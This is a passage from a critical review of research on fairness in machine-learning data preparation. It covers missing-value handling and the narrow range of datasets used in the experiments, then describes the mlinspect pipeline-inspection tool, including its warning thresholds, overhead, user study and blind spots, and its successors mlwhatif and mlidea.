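Most of these researchers advise against deleting incomplete records. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) favoured imputation because it offers a wider range of trade-offs between performance and fairness. Biswas and Rajan found that deletion introduced bias in two *Titanic* programs, while two others that filled in missing values looked fairer. This comparison is weak, however, because the four programs also differ in their other steps. Deletion can do more damage in *Titanic* than in Adult, because a fifth of *Titanic* records are incomplete, against 7% of Adult records.

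Guha and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. In their unrepaired version, they deleted incomplete records from the training data but filled in the blanks in the test data. Replacing deletion with imputation worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it. Arif Khan and colleagues advise "Do not drop your nulls!", but they also found that deletion sometimes improved fairness. They suggest that this can happen when disadvantaged people withhold answers that would count against them.

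The case against deletion is stronger on accuracy than on fairness. On the diabetes data, deletion lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by as much as 0.1. The evidence on fairness is mixed, and FairPrep's null result fits it fairly well. Guha and colleagues found no significant change in nearly half of their comparisons on missing values, and Arif Khan and colleagues found little change as long as the pattern of missing values stayed the same. But cleaning did change fairness in the rest of Guha and colleagues' comparisons, so a data scientist cannot assume from FairPrep's experiment on the Adult dataset that the choice of method is harmless.

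### A dozen datasets

The tens of thousands of models in these experiments provide less evidence than they seem to, because they were trained on few datasets. Together, FairPrep and the three larger experiments use about a dozen datasets, and all four use German Credit. Retraining on German Credit thousands of times makes the results for the people in it more precise but doesn't show whether they hold for another bank's customers. Guha and colleagues think it is time to "retire" Adult, the only one of their datasets in which every detection method flagged significantly different shares of the groups.

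The experiments also start after much of the data preparation is done. Biswas and Rajan left out eight programs for the Home Credit dataset because its data were spread over several files, which the programs combined in different ways. Those programs were the most like the pipelines that Stoyanovich and Schelter worry about. None of the four experiments tests a join or covers preparation code written by a language model.

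Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, found a similar limit in a review of 79 papers. Of the 41 primary studies, 35 modified existing data, six dealt with acquiring more, and none did both. The list is incomplete. It includes Biswas and Rajan but omits FairPrep and Guha and colleagues, perhaps because most of the search terms required the word "AI". Deck and colleagues point out that researchers can learn whether more data would improve fairness only by withholding or adding data.

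The people in public datasets are anonymous, so nobody can check whether a flagged value is wrong. An organisation that runs such a system, like a bank, could compare a random sample of its records, flagged or not, with its original files. This would show whether its error detection misses more mistakes for some groups than for others.

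## mlinspect: checking a pipeline as it runs

mlinspect covers the joins and filters that these experiments mostly left out. It runs an ordinary Python program, measures what share of the rows belongs to each protected group before and after each operation, and warns the user if an operation cuts a group's share sharply. These are measurements of the data, not of the model's predictions.

The idea goes back to fairDAGs, a 2020 library by Ke Yang, Biao Huang, Stoyanovich and Schelter. It drew a pipeline as a dataflow graph, with operations as nodes and the data passing between them as edges, and showed how the mix of groups changed along the way. A year later, *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, by Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, presented mlinspect as a more general tool to which programmers can add their own measurements and rules.

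### The patient-risk pipeline

The running example is an imaginary hospital's program for predicting which patients are at high risk of serious complications. The hospital has a legal duty to make the model work equally well for patients of all ages and races. It interprets this as equal false negative rates for every combination of age group and race.

The program reads one file of personal details and one of clinical histories, and joins them by social security number. It calculates the average number of complications in each age group and labels patients as high-risk if they had more than 1.2 times their group's average. It then drops the columns that the model won't use, including age group, and keeps only patients from certain counties. Finally, it splits the data, fills in missing values, encodes the columns and trains a neural network.

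Grafberger and colleagues point out six possible faults:

| Step | Possible fault | What mlinspect does |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the files | Patients with no clinical history disappear, perhaps more from some groups | Compares group shares before and after |
| Dropping the age column | Later changes in the age mix are hard to detect | Keeps each patient's age group attached to the row |
| Keeping certain counties | The age mix changes | Compares group shares before and after |
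| Filling in missing race with the most frequent value | Minority patients may enter the data as members of the majority | Compares group shares before and after |
| Giving race to the model | This may be illegal | Searches the names of the model's input columns |
| Replacing surnames with embeddings | Rare non-Western names may have none | Counts the missing embeddings |

To use mlinspect, a data scientist writes about five lines of code that name the program's file, the protected columns and the checks to run. The pipeline's code doesn't change.

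### Following the data

Before the program starts, mlinspect replaces certain pandas and scikit-learn functions with its own versions, a technique called monkey patching. Each replacement calls the original function, so the program gets its usual result, and mlinspect gets access to the function's input and output.

mlinspect builds the dataflow graph from these calls. When the program joins the two files, for example, mlinspect looks up which nodes produced the two tables, adds a "join" node with an edge from each of them, and labels the joined table with the new node's identifier. When the program next operates on that table, mlinspect reads the label and extends the graph from that node. The original version reconstructed the graph from the source code after the run and could not handle loops and branches. The current version builds the graph during the run and can handle both, but the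 graph shows only the branches that the program took.

scikit-learn needs extra work. Programmers usually define all the imputation and encoding steps first and then pass in the data with a single command, after which the library calls each step internally. mlinspect intercepts these inner calls too, so it can measure imputation separately from the encoding that follows.

The share of patients in each age group is easy to calculate while the table has an age column. When the program drops that column, mlinspect copies each patient's age group into an annotation on the patient's row, so that it can still count the groups later. Each annotation then has to stay with the right patient. Encoding keeps the rows in order, so the first annotation still belongs to the first row. Filters, joins and splits can remove or reorder rows, so mlinspect adds a temporary column of row numbers before each of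 these operations. Afterwards it uses the numbers to match the remaining rows to their annotations, then deletes the column before the user's program continues.

The same mechanism can trace where a row came from. If a join combines patients p1, p2 and p3 with cost records c1 and c2, the result might have two rows annotated (p1, c1) and (p3, c2), which shows that the join dropped p2.

mlinspect separates measuring from judging. An inspection records facts about the data at each operation, such as the number of rows in each age group, and a check compares those facts with a rule after the run. The user chooses the checks in advance, and mlinspect runs only the inspections they need. It therefore doesn't have to store every intermediate table.

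Annotations could also help the hospital with its obligation, which concerns false negative rates rather than group shares. Grafberger and colleagues describe an inspection that carries the protected columns through to the model's predictions. If the hospital also had the true outcomes, it could compare error rates by age, even though the model never received anyone's age.

### When does a changed share trigger a warning?

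The rule for group shares uses the relative change:

relative change = (share after − share before) / share before

Suppose a table holds six people, three aged 60 and three aged 20. A filter keeps only County A, where two of the 60-year-olds and one of the 20-year-olds live. The share of 20-year-olds falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the relative change is

(1/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) ≈ −0.33.

This is past the example threshold of −0.3, so mlinspect warns the user. The calculation works the same way even if the program dropped the age column before filtering, because the annotations supply the ages.

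The rule is easy to understand, and users can change the threshold, but because it measures relative change, it flags much smaller percentage-point drops in small groups than in large ones. A fall from 2% to 1.3% is a relative change of −0.35 and triggers a warning. A fall from 50% to 36% is a relative change of −0.28 and does not trigger one, although among 5,000 remaining patients it means 700 fewer members of the group than if its share had stayed at 50%.

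Extra sensitivity to minorities is reasonable in a fairness tool, but it also produces false alarms because the rule doesn't test whether chance could explain a change. Suppose three of 150 patients (2%) belong to a group, and a filter unrelated to the group keeps a random 75. There is a 50% chance that at most one of the three remains, which would reduce the group's share to 1.3% or less and trigger a warning.

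A threshold in percentage points has the opposite weakness, because it can miss the loss of a small group. *Blue Elephants Inspecting Pandas*, by Schüle, Scalerandi and colleagues, translates mlinspect's inspections into SQL so that a database can run them faster. Its example uses a threshold of 25 points, which could let a group that makes up 2% of the data disappear without a warning.

mlinspect can also miss gradual losses. It compares each operation only with the one before it, and its developers confirm that it reports nothing if every change stays within the threshold. Three successive relative falls of 20% would take a group's share from 50% to 40%, 32% and finally 25.6%, a loss of almost half, without triggering a warning. Comparing the last table with the first would be an obvious remedy.

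A group's share of the data can also change little even when its members are removed far more often than others. If a filter drops 50 of 1,000 patients, including 40 from a minority of 200, the minority's share falls from 20% to 16.8%, but its members were 16 times as likely to be dropped as everyone else. mlinspect has a separate check that compares these removal rates.

Combinations of attributes also need to be measured. Suppose a table holds 25 young Black patients, 25 young white patients, 25 old Black patients and 25 old white patients. If a filter removes the young Black and old white patients, half of those left are still young and half are still Black, so separate checks on age and race show no change. The hospital's duty covers these combinations. The developers added an inspection for them after a user asked for one.

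Schelter and Stoyanovich's opening imputation example is harder to catch than the table of six faults suggests. Mode imputation filled in 12 blanks as men. Women made up 40 of the 100 rows before and after, so their share did not change. The check raises a warning only if it counts "blank" as a group, because that group's share falls from 12% to zero. If it leaves the blanks out, women's share falls from 45% to 40%, which is well within the threshold.

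In a demonstration at a 2021 database conference, Grafberger and colleagues showed what a user might do after a warning. The county filter cut the share of one racial group, and mlinspect highlighted the filter in the graph and the matching line of code. The user could add another county to the list and run the program again to see whether the warning disappeared. Adding a county is a good fix if the list was arbitrary, but not if the hospital treats patients only from the listed counties. Grafberger and colleagues acknowledge in the demonstration paper that bias detection "cannot be fully automated".

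### Speed, rival tools and six users

In their first tests, Grafberger and colleagues timed a filter, a choice of columns, a join and an encoding step on tables of 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, averaging 20 runs of each. The time mlinspect added grew in proportion to the number of rows, as they had intended, and running several inspections together took little longer than running one. But the added time was large in absolute terms, because pandas and scikit-learn run mostly in fast compiled code while mlinspect goes through the rows in Python.

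In 2022 Grafberger and colleagues, joined by Paul Groth of the University of Amsterdam, published a longer article about the library. They had rewritten two inspections as operations on whole tables, which cut the relative overhead by about a factor of ten. On the largest tables, the inspected operations then took between 1.08 and 4.3 times as long as they did without mlinspect. This faster method was experimental and not part of the public release. All these tests timed single operations. In a pipeline that trains a neural network, training may take so long that the delay goes unnoticed.

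They also considered how much two existing tools would help with the six faults. MLflow, which keeps records of machine learning experiments, can automatically log a model's settings, scores and a few input rows, but not what pandas did to the data beforehand. noWorkflow records function calls in Python programs and stores the tables that pass between them, but it misses the steps that scikit-learn runs internally. With either tool, the data scientist would still have to write code to count the groups. noWorkflow also took about ten times as long as mlinspect on the patient-risk pipeline.

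This comparison shows that mlinspect fills a gap, but it is a weak test. MLflow and noWorkflow have other purposes, and the six faults come from the example that mlinspect's own developers wrote. Comparing mlinspect with a few lines of pandas that print each group's share of the data after each step would have been a more demanding test.

The developers recruited six participants for the user study through their professional networks: a data scientist at a large European retailer, a research engineer, three doctoral students and a master's student. Each heard a 15-minute presentation, watched a demonstration of up to 15 minutes in which mlinspect found a fault, and then worked alone on two similar tasks. The pipeline in the first task used data on criminal reoffending and contained two filters that the developers had planted to distort the group shares. The second used invented healthcare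 data and contained one such fault.

All six completed both tasks within half an hour, and most were much faster on the second. They said that without mlinspect they would have repeatedly changed the code to count the groups by hand, which they expected to be slower and more prone to error. Five said they would use mlinspect again for a suitable problem. The sixth wanted it to help with debugging models first. Four asked for a final report that lists all the possible problems.

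The study is good evidence that people with relevant experience can learn mlinspect quickly, but only weak evidence that it works better than the alternative. Nobody attempted the tasks without it, so the comparison rests on participants' guesses. Participants also knew that each pipeline contained a fault of the kind they had just seen. At work, a data scientist doesn't know whether a pipeline has a fault, and most filters that change group shares may be harmless. The study did not measure how often people would act on false alarms or how soon they would start to ignore the warnings.

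### What mlinspect can miss

If a program uses a function that mlinspect doesn't support, mlinspect skips it and continues. An unusual step therefore doesn't stop the whole run, but a run without warnings may only mean that mlinspect didn't inspect the harmful step. The list of supported functions published in 2022 includes filters written with square brackets, the usual notation in pandas, but not the library's "query" function, which does the same job. Grafberger and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of data science notebooks in which more than half used pandas and more than a quarter used scikit-learn, but these figures don't measure how many programs mlinspect can follow from start to finish.

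Tracing also has limits within the supported functions. When a program groups rows and calculates an average, mlinspect treats the result as a new data source, so it cannot trace the average back to individual patients. If a program removes duplicate rows, mlinspect records only one of the possible originals. Full tracking would be too slow.

The check for forbidden features compares column names with a list. It will find a column called "race" but not the same information under a code such as "q17". It also won't flag surnames and counties, from which a model can often infer race. A hospital's pipeline could pass this check and still produce a model that treats patients differently by race.

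A change in a group's share of the data does not always mean harm, and a step can introduce bias without changing any group's share. mlinspect would not have flagged the rescaling steps that favoured one sex in Biswas and Rajan's experiments, because rescaling removes nobody from the data.

### Rerunning the pipeline without a step

mlwhatif, the most important successor, measures effects directly. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *mlwhatif*, let a user pick the filters or encoding steps to examine. For each one, the software creates a variant of the pipeline that leaves the step out or replaces it with a standard alternative. It runs every variant and reports how accuracy or a fairness measure changes. This automates the experiment that Biswas and Rajan had carried out by hand. If a program deletes incomplete records, the report might show that the gap in false negative rates shrinks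 when the program keeps them.

Other analyses deliberately corrupt the data, for example by deleting values or rescaling numbers, or try different cleaning methods. The user only needs to supply the original program and choose the analysis.

Running dozens of variants could take a long time, but most of their steps are identical. If ten variants differ only in how they encode one column, the software needs to join the tables only once. In *Automating and Optimizing Data-Centric What-If Analyses on Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023), the developers ran four types of analysis on more than 60 pipelines and finished up to 13 times faster than by running the variants one after another. These tests measured only speed, so they don't show whether users find more unfairness or fix it.

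mlwhatif comes much closer than mlinspect to the question that a hospital cares about, though its reports need careful reading. Removing a filter may add people to the test set as well as the training set, in which case the two scores describe different people. Because fairness scores also vary with the random split, one rerun of each variant is not enough. And if two steps each remove the same patients, leaving out either one on its own will appear to have no effect.

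Schelter and colleagues built ArgusEyes to detect mistakes in method, such as letting test data leak into training. It uses mlinspect to trace records through a pipeline and automatically screens the result.

### From mlinspect to mlidea

mlinspect itself has been dormant for some time. The last change to its code dates from February 2024. In September 2025, its GitHub repository had 70 stars and 19 open issues, and nobody had reported a problem or proposed a change in the previous year. Grafberger opened 38 of the 46 issues in the project's history, which suggests few outside users. The software also depends on versions of pandas and scikit-learn from 2020 and 2021, so anyone who wants to check a current program would probably have to update mlinspect first. It did find a use in teaching, as Grafberger and colleagues gave it to students on a data science course.

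The research has continued, mostly without Stoyanovich. In *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, Grafberger (2024) names two weaknesses of the earlier tools: mlinspect examines operations one at a time, and users must know in advance what kind of error they are looking for. All of this work also requires programs to use recognisable library functions. Lester, another library in the series, addresses this by rewriting messy code into a cleaner form, according to *Declarative machine learning pipeline management via logical query plans*.

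The newest tool in the series is mlidea. As a data scientist edits a program, mlidea runs hidden variants of it, called "shadow pipelines", which look for problems, try out repairs and measure the results. Grafberger, Groth and Schelter (2025) demonstrate three of them. One finds wrongly labelled records, another tests how well the pipeline copes with typing errors and missing values, and the third searches for parts of the data where the model does badly. In one example, the model performs poorly on social media posts in Bengali, and mlidea recommends translating them first. A language model can suggest repairs and insert them into the program.

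Fairness has become less prominent in the later systems. It was the main purpose of mlinspect and one of three analyses in the mlwhatif demonstration, but none of mlidea's three shadow pipelines is specifically about protected groups. The third might find that a model performs poorly for older women, if the data includes age and sex, but it would not report a filter that had removed them from the data.

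Grafberger and colleagues contrast mlidea with coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which they say suggest code changes without measuring the effect on the model. That contrast has weakened quickly, because coding agents now also run programs. A data scientist can ask one to remove a county filter, retrain the model and compare false negative rates by age, but still has to think to ask and to decide which patients belong in the comparison.
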